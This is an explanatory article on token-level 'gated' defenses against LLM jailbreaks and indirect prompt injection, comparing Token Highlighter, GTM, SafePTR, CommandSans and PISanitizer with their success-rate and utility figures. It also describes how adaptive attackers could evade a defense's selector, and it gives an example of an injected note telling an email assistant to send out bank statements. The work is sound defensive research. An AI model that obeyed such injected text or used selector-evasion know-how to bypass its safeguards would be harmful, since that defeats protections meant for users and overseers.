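# Defenses that intervene only on risky tokens, and how attackers evade the selector

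## Background: defenses that choose where to act

A gated defense is a safeguard for a language model or a vision-language model (which accepts images as well as text) that intervenes on a few selected parts of what the model processes and leaves the rest unchanged. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and attackers look for inputs that defeat the training. Many safeguards block a suspicious input entirely. A gated defense instead scores each small piece of the input, or of the model's internal processing, for how risky it looks, and then masks, deletes, shrinks or redirects only the pieces that score as risky.

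### Tokens, embeddings, activations and gradients

Tokens are the pieces of a model's input. In text, a token is a word, part of a word or a single character, according to Google's *Introduction to Large Language Models*; in an image, it is a patch of the picture. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that it learned in training. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the embeddings of redwoods and sequoias are more similar than those of redwoods and coconut palms. An image encoder does the same job for pictures. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) writes the encoder's output as a sequence e₁, …, eₙ, which enters the model alongside the text embeddings. A defense can then handle an image patch and a word in the same way, since each is one vector at one position.

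The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position with information from other positions, so the vector for "bank" comes to differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations, and a defense can act on them while the model is writing. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) reads and alters the activation hₜ at one chosen layer, where t is the number of tokens produced so far.

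Many selectors rely on gradients, which measure how sensitive a model's output is to each token. If L is a number the model computes, such as the probability of a particular reply, then the gradient of L with respect to a token's embedding xᵢ has one entry for each number in xᵢ. Each entry is the rate at which L changes as that number changes. Designers usually reduce the gradient to its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a gradient of (3, 4) has norm 5. If xᵢ moves by a small distance ε, L changes by at most about ε times the norm, so the same small move can change L about ten times as much for a token with norm 5 as for a token with norm 0.5.

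A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes around the current input, but deleting a token is a large change, so a gradient score only estimates what an intervention will do. Computing the score also requires a backward pass through the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which the model's operator has but an outside user of a hosted model normally does not.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

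In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. In the form of prompt injection that most concerns defenders of AI agents, a third party plants an instruction in a web page, email or document, and the model treats it as a command when it processes the material. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from the direct kind, which comes from the user, and they observe that it often harms the user.

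Papers distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking in different ways. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) separates them by objective, with injection hijacking the system's task and jailbreaking extracting content that a policy forbids, but notes that the two often combine. Zhang and colleagues treat jailbreaks as an extreme form of prompt injection. For a gated defense, the attacker's identity is a more useful criterion because it determines which tokens the attacker writes. A jailbreaker writes the whole prompt, while someone who tampers with a web page writes only part of that page, and the defender at least knows where the untrusted text begins. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) use this distinction in *CommandSans*, where they assume an honest user and clean only what comes back from tools, such as websites, emails and database queries.

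### Score, gate, intervention

Gated defenses differ a great deal in detail but share a pattern. A selector gives each token i a score sᵢ. A rule turns the scores into gates mᵢ, each either 0 or 1. The intervention, a function g, then changes the tokens whose gate is 1:

xᵢ′ = g(xᵢ) if mᵢ = 1, and xᵢ′ = xᵢ if mᵢ = 0.

An early example, *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025), scores the tokens of a prompt by gradient norm, selects the top quarter and shrinks their embeddings. Other choices of g set the vector to zero or, in activation steering, add a fixed direction to it. Eshraghi and colleagues write steering as h′ = h + m·α·v, where v is the direction and α is the steering strength. Deletion follows the same pattern, except that it removes the selected token from the sequence.

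Three rules for the gate are common. Threshold selection sets mᵢ = 1 wherever sᵢ reaches a fixed value τ. Top-k selection takes the k highest scores, whatever their size; k may also grow with the length of the input, such as a quarter of its tokens. A budget rule fixes the share of tokens the defense may touch on average. The designer scores a sample of text beforehand, finds the value that the desired share of tokens exceeds, and uses it as the threshold. This suits defenses that act during generation, when the full set of tokens is not yet available to rank.

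The harmless request "Please send the signed form to Maria before Friday noon" has ten words, each treated here as one token. The scores below are invented for a selector that looks for commands. The budget is 20 percent, and the designer used a sample to set the threshold for that budget at 0.28.

| Token | Score sᵢ | Threshold 0.5 | Top-3 | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
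| send | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| signed | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| form | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maria | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| before | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| noon | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The budget rule changes four tokens here, twice its average share, and changes fewer than average in blander sentences. Since the request is harmless, every 1 in the table is a mistake, and how much harm it does depends on the intervention. Deletion under the threshold rule leaves "Please the signed form to Maria before noon", which has no verb and the wrong deadline. Shrinking does less harm. If the embedding of "send" began as (0.6, −0.2, …), halving it gives (0.3, −0.1, …), so the model still receives a faint version of the word.

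Top-3 selection cannot avoid this kind of mistake, because it picks three tokens from every input, even a harmless one. A threshold can select no tokens at all, as a threshold of 0.9 would in this sentence. But thresholds depend on the absolute size of the scores. If all ten scores were divided by ten, the threshold of 0.5 would select nothing, while top-3 would still pick the same three words.

### Why designers want selectivity

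The simplest alternative is to block any input that looks suspicious. Das and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as an email account or a banking site on a user's behalf. With no attack under way, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69.07 percent of the tasks without a defense and 7.22 percent with a detector that halted the agent whenever it flagged something. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure fell from 88.66 to 8.25 percent. None of the tested attacks succeeded against the detector, but an agent that is halted this often has little chance to carry out an attack.

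Both models are old, and these poor results reflect one detector's false alarms more than blocking in general. A more accurate detector would lose less. But when a blocking defense wrongly flags one sentence, the whole task can fail, whereas a token-level defense that makes the same error loses only that sentence. False alarms also add up because, as Das and colleagues point out, nearly all real traffic is harmless. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack and a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 9,990 harmless ones and at most 1,000 attacks. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) is motivated by the same problem and works at the sentence level, removing malicious directives while keeping the rest of the prompt.

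A defense could instead alter every token, but Eshraghi and colleagues report that steering every generated token reduces fluency. Intervening only on selected tokens can also degrade the output. Earlier work found that deleting suspicious tokens considerably worsens a model's answers to harmless queries, so Hu and colleagues shrink the tokens' embeddings instead.

A selective defense can protect a model with less overhead, but only if an attack's effect is concentrated in a few tokens and the selector gives those tokens high risk scores. Zhang and colleagues found such concentration in adversarial images, which contain small deliberate changes that mislead a model. Blanking out most stretches of image tokens did not significantly affect the attack, but blanking out certain narrow stretches sharply reduced its success. Whether such tokens also receive high scores depends on the selector,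 and perhaps on the attacker.

### Measures of success and failure

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of 272 papers, write it for harmful requests as an average,

ASR = (1/|S|) · Σ Y(s),

where S is the set of requests and Y(s) is 1 if a judge, usually another model, labels the response to request s harmful, and 0 otherwise. They insist that the number belongs to a whole configuration of model, attack, defense, sample and judge. In their own experiments the measured benefit of one defense changed sign when they switched judges.

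A low ASR does not always indicate safety either. In 20.3 percent of matched cases on the open-weight models that Hong and colleagues ran themselves, the model answered the plain harmful request but failed to give a harmful answer after the attack reworded it. Sometimes the model could not follow the rewording. A defense that garbles its input could lower ASR in the same way, which is another reason to measure its effect on ordinary tasks.

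That effect is utility, the quality of a model's work on harmless inputs. Das and colleagues measure utility by counting completed tasks. Hu and colleagues use a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the protected model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. *PISanitizer* (2025), which removes injected tokens before the main model processes a text, lists efficiency as another goal because a slow defense delays every request.

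Selectors make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless token that the selector picks, like "send" in the example. *PARSE* (2026) hypothesizes that a tagger like the one in *CommandSans* may mistake the "shall" in legal documents for an instruction, but Das and colleagues saw no significant loss of utility on their own benchmarks. A miss is a token that is part of an attack but that the selector doesn't pick. Counting misses does not give the ASR, because a defense may miss half of an injected instruction and still stop it from working, or catch most of it and leave enough for the attack to succeed.

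### What the attacker knows

Any ASR also depends on how much the attacker is assumed to know. The weakest attacker doesn't know about the defense and builds the attack against the unprotected model. The evaluation then replays this static attack against the protected model. A stronger attacker can submit inputs to the protected system and observe its outputs, but can't see its internals. The strongest has the code and weights of both the model and the selector, and can compute every score that the defender will compute.

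Security researchers call access through queries alone *black-box*, full knowledge *white-box* and the range between them *gray-box*. These labels can mislead because knowing the model is different from knowing the defense. An attack that takes no account of the selector is static, even if the attacker has every weight of the model. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense and targets its weak point. Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as white-box and ask for strong ones in any evaluation, because researchers have repeatedly published defenses that withstood weak attackers and then failed against better ones. Attackers can realistically have full knowledge of a defense, since researchers often release the code, as Zhang and colleagues did.

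An attacker who knows how a gated defense's selector works can try to keep every gate at 0. The formula above then gives xᵢ′ = xᵢ for every i, and the protected model behaves exactly like the unprotected one. The scores that set the gates depend on the input, and the attacker writes some or all of it. Does a defense that acts only where the input looks risky fail when an attacker can control those appearances?

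An attacker must lower the tokens' scores while keeping the attack working, and these goals may conflict. If a selector scores tokens by their influence on the model, a token with no influence escapes selection but also does no harm. A selector that looks for the grammar of commands lacks this protection, because text can steer a model without sounding like an order. *PARSE* describes injections that read like ordinary professional language and have no syntactic signs of an instruction. As of June 2026, it reported no known tests of token-level tagging against them.

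## Selecting input tokens by their influence on the model

Two gated defenses select tokens by their influence on the model. Token Highlighter measures this influence in text prompts, and Zhang and colleagues' Gradient Token Masking (GTM) measures it in images. A third defense, SafePTR, instead selects tokens by comparing them with a safety instruction. All three use top-k selection and rely on an attack's effect being concentrated in a small share of the tokens.

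### Shrinking the words that affect agreement

Jailbroken models often begin their replies with an affirmation such as "Sure, here is". Hu and colleagues built Token Highlighter around this habit. Before the model replies, the defense computes how likely the model is to answer the prompt with a fixed sentence, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." If x₁, …, xₙ are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and y is the fixed sentence, the *affirmation loss* is

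L = −log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ).

The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to agreeing. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

A single backward pass yields the gradient of this loss for every token, and the norm of the gradient is the token's score:

sᵢ = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ.

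The defense ranks the tokens by score, takes the top share α and multiplies their embeddings by a factor β between 0 and 1. The model then writes its real reply to the altered prompt. Hu and colleagues set α to 0.25 throughout, and β to 0.3 for Vicuna-7B and 0.5 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. In a 40-token prompt to Vicuna, the defense would shrink ten embeddings to 30 percent of their size and leave the other thirty unchanged.

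Because a norm has no sign, the score measures how much a token affects the model's agreement, but not whether it makes agreement more or less likely. A word that makes the model more likely to refuse can also have a large gradient, so the defense may shrink it along with the words that make agreement more likely.

Hu and colleagues looked at which tokens the defense picked in a few prompts. When an attack had appended a string of gibberish, every token picked was in that string. When an attack had rewritten the request as role-play, the tokens picked included the role-play setup and an instruction to begin with an affirmation. In harmless questions, and in harmful ones without a jailbreak, the defense picked words and punctuation such as "How", "Please" and "?". These tokens signal a request, so it makes sense that they affect the model's readiness to agree.

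In the main test, Hu and colleagues applied six jailbreak methods to 100 harmful requests. Token Highlighter lowered the average ASR on Vicuna from 0.730 to 0.142. Gradient Cuff, a detector that blocks whole prompts, lowered it to 0.243, the best result among the competing defenses that preserved utility. LLaMA-2 is hard to jailbreak, and every defense brought its ASR close to zero, so the results on that model are little help in judging the selector.

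To test the selector separately from the intervention, Hu and colleagues shrank the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens. This protected the model less well, so the gradient score does find tokens that matter to these attacks. Random selection also left utility almost unchanged, so the effect on harmless prompts seems to depend less on which tokens the defense shrinks than on how many it shrinks and by how much.

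The choice of β has a large effect. Hu and colleagues also combined Token Highlighter with Self Reminder, a standing instruction that tells the model to behave responsibly, and varied β:

| Defense | ASR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self Reminder alone | 0.427 | 0.684 |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.4 | 0.248 | 0.599 |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.536 |
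| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.328 |

Going from 0.4 to 0.3 cuts ASR by more than 90% and lowers the win rate by about six percentage points. Going down to 0.2 prevents hardly any more attacks and lowers the win rate by another 21 points. A developer would have to find this narrow useful range for each model.

Token Highlighter did less well in a later comparison. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) used it as a baseline for a new defense on four other models: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 2-9B. They tested only jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded, so the undefended ASR was 1.00. Token Highlighter reduced the ASR to an average of 0.48, with a range from 0.25 on Gemma 2 to 0.76 on Mistral. The average win rate fell only slightly, from 83.15 to 82.91 percent.

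A smaller β would have brought the defense's ASR below 0.48. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose the β that brought its ASR closest to that of their new method, which was 0.5, the mildest of the three values they tried. The judge and the mix of attacks also differed from those in the original test. Even so, the setting that barely reduced utility let about half of the attacks through.

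*Attention Slipping* also suggests that shrinking works because jailbreak text pulls attention away from the harmful request, and shrinking some of that text gives the model's safety training another chance to respond. Attention determines how much each position draws on the others. Hu and colleagues measured the attention that a model gives to the request, relative to what the request receives when it stands alone. As an attack improved its added text against Gemma 2, the median of this ratio fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. When they then applied Token Highlighter with smaller and smaller values of β, attention to the request rose again and ASR fell. This evidence is only correlational. Shrinking tokens also damages the attack text in other ways, which could lower ASR by itself.

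### Blanking image tokens

GTM came from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues slid a window along the sequence of image tokens, set the embeddings inside it to zero and measured ASR at each position. Only a few narrow stretches of tokens mattered to the attack. The researchers repeated the test with an attack confined to one patch of the picture and with a jailbreak image. The published graphs all come from one model, Qwen2-VL, and each uses a universal image, which works with many different prompts, so they are narrow evidence for a general claim about image attacks. The results also show only that certain tokens are necessary for an attack. Zhang and colleagues describe those tokens as sufficient for the full attack, but showing that would require a test that keeps them and blanks everything else. A defense only needs the tokens to be necessary, since removing them then stops the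 attack.

Sliding a window over every incoming image would be slow, and the defender would need to know what a successful attack looks like. Scoring tokens by gradients is faster. Ideally, the score would be the gradient of the probability of the attacker's whole target text, but a defender usually doesn't know that text. A score that takes less compute uses the gradient of the probability of only the reply's first token.

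This cheaper score fails when the attack's first token is the one that the model would have produced anyway. Suppose that a reply to the clean image would almost certainly begin with "I", and that the attacker's target begins with "I" too. Let π(t) be the probability of token t and z(t) its *logit*, the raw number from which the model computes that probability. Then

∇ log π("I") = ∇z("I") − Σ π(t) ∇z(t),

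where the sum runs over all possible tokens t. When π("I") is close to 1, the sum is close to ∇z("I") and the two terms nearly cancel. Every image token then has a gradient close to zero, and the little that remains reflects the model's ordinary preference for "I" and not the attack.

GTM looks inside the model instead. Let h₁ be the activation in the last layer from which the model predicts its first output token. The score of image token j is

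sⱼ = ‖∇‖h₁‖‖, with the gradient taken with respect to eⱼ.

The inner norm is the length of h₁, and the outer norm is the size of the gradient of that length. A token scores high if a small change to it would make h₁ noticeably longer or shorter. Zhang and colleagues argue that h₁ also reflects what the model will write after its first token. They prove, under strong assumptions, that this score ranks tokens in almost the same order as the ideal score would.

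The defense then sets the top 5 percent of image tokens to zero. Zhang and colleagues chose that share because masking more tokens barely reduced ASR further and hurt performance on ordinary tasks. Computing the scores takes one forward and backward pass, so the average response time rises only from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

GTM performs strongly against static attacks. One set of adversarial images was designed for five goals, including breaching privacy and hijacking the answer. GTM reduced its average ASR from 90.54 percent to 0 on Qwen2-VL, from 99.09 to 1.64 percent on Phi-3-Vision and from 99.64 to 1.27 percent on LLaVA-1.5. DiffPure, which uses a separate image-generating model to clean the whole picture, reduced it to 0 on all three models but also distorted lettering. In one example, this made the model misread the prices of two bottles of wine. Zhang and colleagues report higher ASRs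 for adaptive attacks.

GTM was less effective against some static attacks whose patch could move around the image. It reduced ASR from 100 percent to 0 when the patch was fixed, but from 48.18 to 13.64 percent in one setting where the patch could move, so more than a quarter of the successful attacks still worked. This may be because an attack built to succeed from many positions depends less on any particular token.

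Attacks whose first token matched the natural one also remained a problem. Their ASR was 30.91 percent with the first-token score and 24.55 percent with GTM's score, while attacks with a different first token had an ASR of 0.91 percent with either score. GTM's score therefore brings only a modest improvement in the case for which Zhang and colleagues designed it. The percentages are consistent with 110 attempts, in which case GTM's score stopped seven more matching-token attacks than the first-token score. The benefit was clearer in further tests on two jailbreak methods that control how the reply begins. Replacing the first-token score with GTM's reduced ASR from 13.08 to 7.88 percent on one and from 31.54 to 20.19 percent on the other.

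Three attacks that altered both the image and the text prompt also remained partly effective under GTM, with ASRs between 10.00 and 24.55 percent. GTM masks only image tokens, so it leaves the attacker's text in place.

### Pruning inside the model and restoring later

In *SafePTR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) intervene on activations inside the model and cover both text and images. To find the layers where attacks take effect, they removed the activations of whichever part of the input carried the attack, a few consecutive layers at a time, and measured the change in ASR. Removing them from two to four early-middle layers cut ASR from 67.3 to 4.2 percent, while removing them from later layers helped much less. SafePTR therefore acts at layers 7 and 8 of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and at layers 4 and 5 of DeepSeek-VL2.

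The selector needs a reference point for safe behavior. Chen and colleagues use a fixed instruction that tells the model to answer safely and to apologize if the content is harmful. If v is a token's activation at one of these layers and r is that of the safety instruction, the distance between them is

d = 1 − cos(v, r).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so a larger d means the token is less similar to the instruction. SafePTR removes the 10 percent of tokens with the largest distances. It ranks image and text tokens separately because their typical distances from the instruction differ.

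This score measures a token's distance from the safety instruction, not its influence on the reply. In an image of a violent scene, the tokens with large distances covered armed figures and smoke, but also pieces of the background. Chen and colleagues suggest that such background tokens may also disturb the model's safeguards, though some may just be unlike the instruction and play no part in the attack. The opposite error matters more for security, since a token could strongly affect the reply and still lie close to the safety instruction, in which case SafePTR would leave it in place.

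Removing a tenth of the tokens deprives the later layers of useful information. To recover it, SafePTR also runs the same layers in parallel without pruning. After the last vulnerable layer, it fills the gaps with activations from the unpruned run, so the later layers receive a full-length sequence. These activations come from the tokens that the selector judged harmful. Restoring them is safe only if those tokens do their damage in the two layers where they were missing, as the layer experiment suggests for the attacks that Chen and colleagues tested.

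On LLaVA-1.5, SafePTR reduced ASR from 51.0 to 1.6 percent on FigStep, a benchmark that presents harmful instructions as text in a picture. On MM-SafetyBench, which also uses generated pictures, ASR fell from 52.3 to 1.2 percent. The weakest average result was 8.0 percent, down from 44.7 percent, for MiniGPT-4 on MM-SafetyBench. These attacks convey harmful content through readable words and recognizable scenes, whereas GTM targets faint perturbations, so these results are evidence about a different kind of image attack.

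### What the defenses cost on harmless inputs

Top-k selection also alters harmless inputs, so the table compares scores with and without each defense when there is no attack. MM-Vet tests a range of image-understanding skills, and HR-Bench-4K contains questions about very small objects in large images.

| Defense | Model | Benchmark | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Highlighter, β = 0.5 | Average of four | AlpacaEval win rate | 83.15 | 82.91 |
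| GTM | Qwen2-VL-7B | MM-Vet | 62.3 | 56.8 |
| GTM | Qwen2-VL-7B | HR-Bench-4K | 67.62 | 61.75 |
| SafePTR, pruning only | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-Vet | 30.3 | 24.5 |
| SafePTR, with restoration | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-Vet | 30.3 | 32.3 |

The GTM figures, including the 5.5-point drop on MM-Vet, come from the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper. The main text reports virtually no loss on that benchmark. A different model or setting might explain the discrepancy, but anyone who plans to use GTM with Qwen2-VL should expect the larger loss.

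Zhang and colleagues added HR-Bench-4K to test whether GTM blanks the tokens needed to answer a question about one tiny object, since those tokens could stand out as sharply as those of an attack. Accuracy fell by 5.87 points, about as much as on MM-Vet, so GTM doesn't seem to affect small objects more than others. Still, each drop is close to 9 percent of the undefended score, and users accept that loss on every image, although most images contain no attack.

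SafePTR's pruning step hurts performance even more, lowering the MM-Vet score by 19 percent. With restoration, the defended model does better than the undefended one, which is surprising because the defense adds no knowledge. Chen and colleagues also found small gains in the total score on the other two models. On DeepSeek-VL2, however, the score for reading text in images fell from 56.7 to 49.9 even though the total rose from 51.3 to 53.0. Restoration also reduced ASR on FigStep from 3.8 to 1.6 percent, although putting suspicious material back should, if anything, help the attacker.

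Token Highlighter changes by far the largest share of tokens and shows the smallest loss in the table. The benchmarks and models differ, so a direct comparison is unreliable, but the figures are consistent with the β experiment, which showed that mildly changing many tokens can cause a smaller loss than erasing a few. The mild setting also stopped fewer attacks.

### Does an attack's effect sit in a few tokens?

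Chen and colleagues make the strongest claim about how few tokens matter, reporting that less than 1 percent of tokens in the early-middle layers are responsible for unsafe behavior. They counted the tokens whose distance from the safety instruction exceeded a threshold. On MM-SafetyBench, the share was 0.62 percent for LLaVA-1.5, 0.93 percent for MiniGPT-4 and 1.66 percent for DeepSeek-VL2, so it was below 1 percent for only two of the three models. The count also depends on the threshold, and a large distance doesn't prove that a token causes unsafe behavior.

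Their pruning experiment is a better test, and it points the other way:

| Share of tokens pruned | ASR on FigStep (%) | ASR on MM-SafetyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| 2.5% | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Most of the attacks survived when 2.5 percent of the tokens were pruned. If 0.62 percent of the tokens caused the unsafe replies and the selector ranked those tokens highest, that pruning should have stopped nearly every attack. Either the effect involves several times as many tokens as that 0.62 percent, or the selector ranks other tokens above the ones responsible. Five percent is still a small share, so the experiment supports a weaker form of the premise.

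Studies that try to explain individual jailbreaks offer independent evidence. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, paired each successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refuses. They then edited the model's activations on the jailbreak one step at a time, each step changing one token along one interpretable direction to match the corresponding activation on the plain request. On Llama 3.1-8B, six to eight such changes in early layers restored the refusal on average. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine, from layer 36 onward. Earlier work had steered the activations at every position of the input, between 50 and 200 tokens, to get the same effect.

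This strongly supports the idea that a small intervention can stop a jailbreak, although Kumar and Ahuja counted a reply as a refusal when its first token matched that of the original refusal, and they acknowledge that this sometimes misjudges the full reply. The result doesn't imply that only a few tokens cause the jailbreak. If many tokens together have just enough influence to stop a model from refusing, a few well-chosen changes could make it refuse again. The method also copies activations from the plain request, which a defender facing a disguised request doesn't have.

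Kumar and Ahuja also report two findings that complicate gated defenses. First, the tokens that matter change with depth. In the early layers of Llama 3.1, most of the useful changes fell on words and punctuation in the user's request, while in the middle layers they shifted toward punctuation and the chat template, the fixed markers that a system places around a user's message. Token Highlighter scores only the user's own tokens, and only where they enter the model. Second, ranking all changes once and applying the top ones worked less well than the full method, which ranked them again after every change. Token Highlighter and GTM rank all tokens in a single pass, so they may lose something, since the first intervention can change how much the remaining tokens matter.

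Other studies find that influence is concentrated in one part of the prompt or one path through the model, which can still involve many tokens. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that, for attacks that append text to a request, blocking attention from that text to the chat template consistently made the attack fail, while blocking other paths did so only occasionally. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) attributes the weakening of one group of safety-related attention heads (components that carry information between positions) in Llama-3-70B to the text wrapped around the request. The harmful words themselves had a median effect near zero on those heads, and another group of heads continued to signal danger. *JailNewsBench* (2026), a benchmark on generating fake news, similarly reports that the added jailbreak wording was crucial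 to an attack's success, while the original instruction contributed more to the quality of the fake news.

These results favor selectors that find the wrapping, as Token Highlighter did in the examples Hu and colleagues inspected. But the wrapping can be most of the prompt. If it makes up 80 of 100 tokens, a defense that selects a quarter of the prompt leaves at least 55 wrapping tokens untouched. Whether those are enough for a jailbreak depends on how evenly the attack's effect is spread across the wrapping tokens.

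*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against using concentrated influence to detect attacks. It maps how strongly each token position contributes to the model's next output token. In failed attacks, the strongest connections clustered on the text that the attacker had appended. In successful attacks, they came from a wider range of positions, as they did for a harmless request about baking a cake. The study links this difference to a measure of rerouted influence that correlates with attack success (r = 0.461, p = 0.010). This correlation explains about a fifth of the variation, and the r and p values correspond to a sample of only about 30 cases, so the pattern needs confirmation on more attacks. If it holds, a selector that looks for concentrated influence will find failed attacks more easily than successful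 ones.

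## Finding and deleting injected instructions

A selector's task is easier with prompt injection than with jailbreaking. An injected instruction is usually a sentence or two inside a document that the user wants the model to read, so the tokens to remove are few and adjacent, and deleting them leaves the useful text in place.

Three systems from 2025 find and delete injected instructions. CommandSans looks for instruction-like wording, while PISanitizer and Rennervate look at which tokens draw a model's attention.

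### Tagging instructions to an AI

CommandSans applies a rule from computer security that data should not contain commands. When a tool returns a web page or an email, a small language model with 279 million parameters labels whether each token is part of an instruction to an AI system. CommandSans deletes the instruction tokens and passes the rest to the agent. Das and colleagues chose a model that can label text but cannot carry out requests, because an attacker can get a more capable model to leave an injection unmarked. This happened when they tried using GPT-4 to label the tokens.

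The tagger labels instructions addressed to an AI, whether or not they are malicious. Malice is hard to judge from the text alone because it depends on context. A request to forward an invoice, for example, may be an attack in one inbox and routine in another. It is easier to tell whether a sentence addresses an AI, and Das and colleagues expect few legitimate tool outputs to contain such sentences. In one of their training examples, a letter asks its human reader to mail an application and make a payment, and a note after it tells the reader's email assistant to send out bank statements. Only the note is labeled as an instruction.

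This choice also makes training data easy to find. GPT-4 labeled 4,000 samples of instructions and tool use, none of them attacks, and a manual check found fewer than 5 percent mislabeled. An extended version of CommandSans adds more than 5,000 artificial tool outputs containing labeled injections.

Das and colleagues also trained a similar tagger to mark only malicious text, to test whether marking instructions works better. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this tagger lowered ASR from 34.67 to 21.92 percent, while the extended CommandSans lowered it to 3.48 percent. But the two taggers also differed in the amount of training data and how finely it was labeled. An appendix has a cleaner comparison, with the same model and source of attack texts and mainly the labels changed. It used F1, which combines precision (the share of marked tokens that belong to instructions) with recall (the share of instruction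 tokens that are marked). Labeling instructions instead of malicious text raised F1 from 0.647 to 0.945 on AgentDojo tool outputs, but made no real difference on outputs from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. The answer key marked instructions, which favors the tagger trained to find them.

The table compares both versions of CommandSans with the blocking detector. BIPIA is a benchmark of realistic emails, articles, tables and code with varied instructions hidden in them. All figures are percentages for GPT-4o.

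| Measure | No defense | Blocking detector | CommandSans | CommandSans, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, ASR | 34.67 | 0.00 | 5.80 | 3.48 |
| AgentDojo, utility without attack | 69.07 | 7.22 | 74.23 | 77.32 |
| AgentDojo, utility under attack | 46.89 | 7.80 | 63.01 | 63.75 |
| BIPIA email, ASR | 68.50 | 6.50 | 5.50 | 18.50 |
| BIPIA summaries, ASR | 61.50 | 63.00 | 3.50 | 9.50 |
| BIPIA tables, ASR | 63.00 | 56.00 | 11.00 | 45.00 |
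| BIPIA code, ASR | 35.50 | 37.50 | 35.00 | 33.00 |

On AgentDojo, CommandSans stops most attacks and the agent still does its work. The apparent gain in utility without an attack is eight of 97 tasks and may be chance, since deleting text from harmless tool outputs gives the agent no new information. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the basic version instead reduced utility from 79.38 to 68.04 percent. The average ASR also obscures the result on AgentDojo's travel tasks, where 11.43 percent of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded both without a defense and with the extended version.

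CommandSans may also do better on AgentDojo than it would elsewhere. Das and colleagues monitored the tagger on the benchmark's tool outputs during development, and their labeling prompt for GPT-4 included an example in the style of the benchmark's attack. BIPIA is a more independent test, and its results depend heavily on the kind of data. Neither version helps much on code, where Das and colleagues found that the tagger neutralized the instructions but left the accompanying malicious code in the text. On tables, the extended version lets through four times as many attacks as the basic one, so it is a poor choice for an agent that reads spreadsheets even though it scores better on AgentDojo. Das and colleagues attribute the weaker results on code and tables to training data that does not resemble either.

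### Following the model's attention

PISanitizer finds injected instructions without a trained tagger. It gives the text to an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, tells it to follow any instructions in the text, and has it generate one token. If the text contains an instruction, the model starts to follow it, and the output token should attend most to that instruction's tokens. PISanitizer deletes those tokens and passes the remaining text to the main model, which can be a different model.

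Each layer of the model has many attention heads. If a is the attention that the output token gives to token k in head h of layer l, and H is the number of heads per layer, then the score of token k is

sₖ = maxₗ (1/H) Σₕ a(k, l, h).

The formula averages a token's attention over the heads in each layer and then keeps the highest of these layer averages. Suppose a token has an average attention of 0.001 in 31 layers and 0.04 in one. Its score is 0.04, which is above PISanitizer's threshold of 0.01, whereas an average over all 32 layers would be about 0.002.

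PISanitizer then smooths the scores along the text, finds the peaks, and groups peaks that lie within about ten tokens of each other. If the highest score in the strongest group exceeds the threshold, it deletes the whole run of tokens around those peaks. It repeats the process up to five times in case the attacker planted several instructions.

The artificial instruction matters because models also attend to useful text. When the researchers replaced the instruction with the user's question, PISanitizer deleted passages that the main model needed, and the score on a question-answering task fell from 0.59 to 0.42 with no attack.

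*PISanitizer* reports tests on six tasks, such as summarizing government reports and completing code, with inputs typically thousands of tokens long. Six kinds of attack succeeded 27 to 100 percent of the time without a defense and at most 4 percent with PISanitizer. On clean texts, PISanitizer removed fewer than one token on average and left task performance unchanged. On attacked texts, its precision was 0.80 and its recall 0.90, so about a tenth of the injected tokens typically remained without making the attack work.

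Cleaning a text took about 1.8 seconds on average on an H100 GPU. The total time to produce an answer rose from 9.55 to 10.14 seconds for clean texts and from 10.05 to 12.03 seconds under one common attack. PromptLocate, an earlier system that finds injections by classifying many segments of the text, took more than ten minutes.
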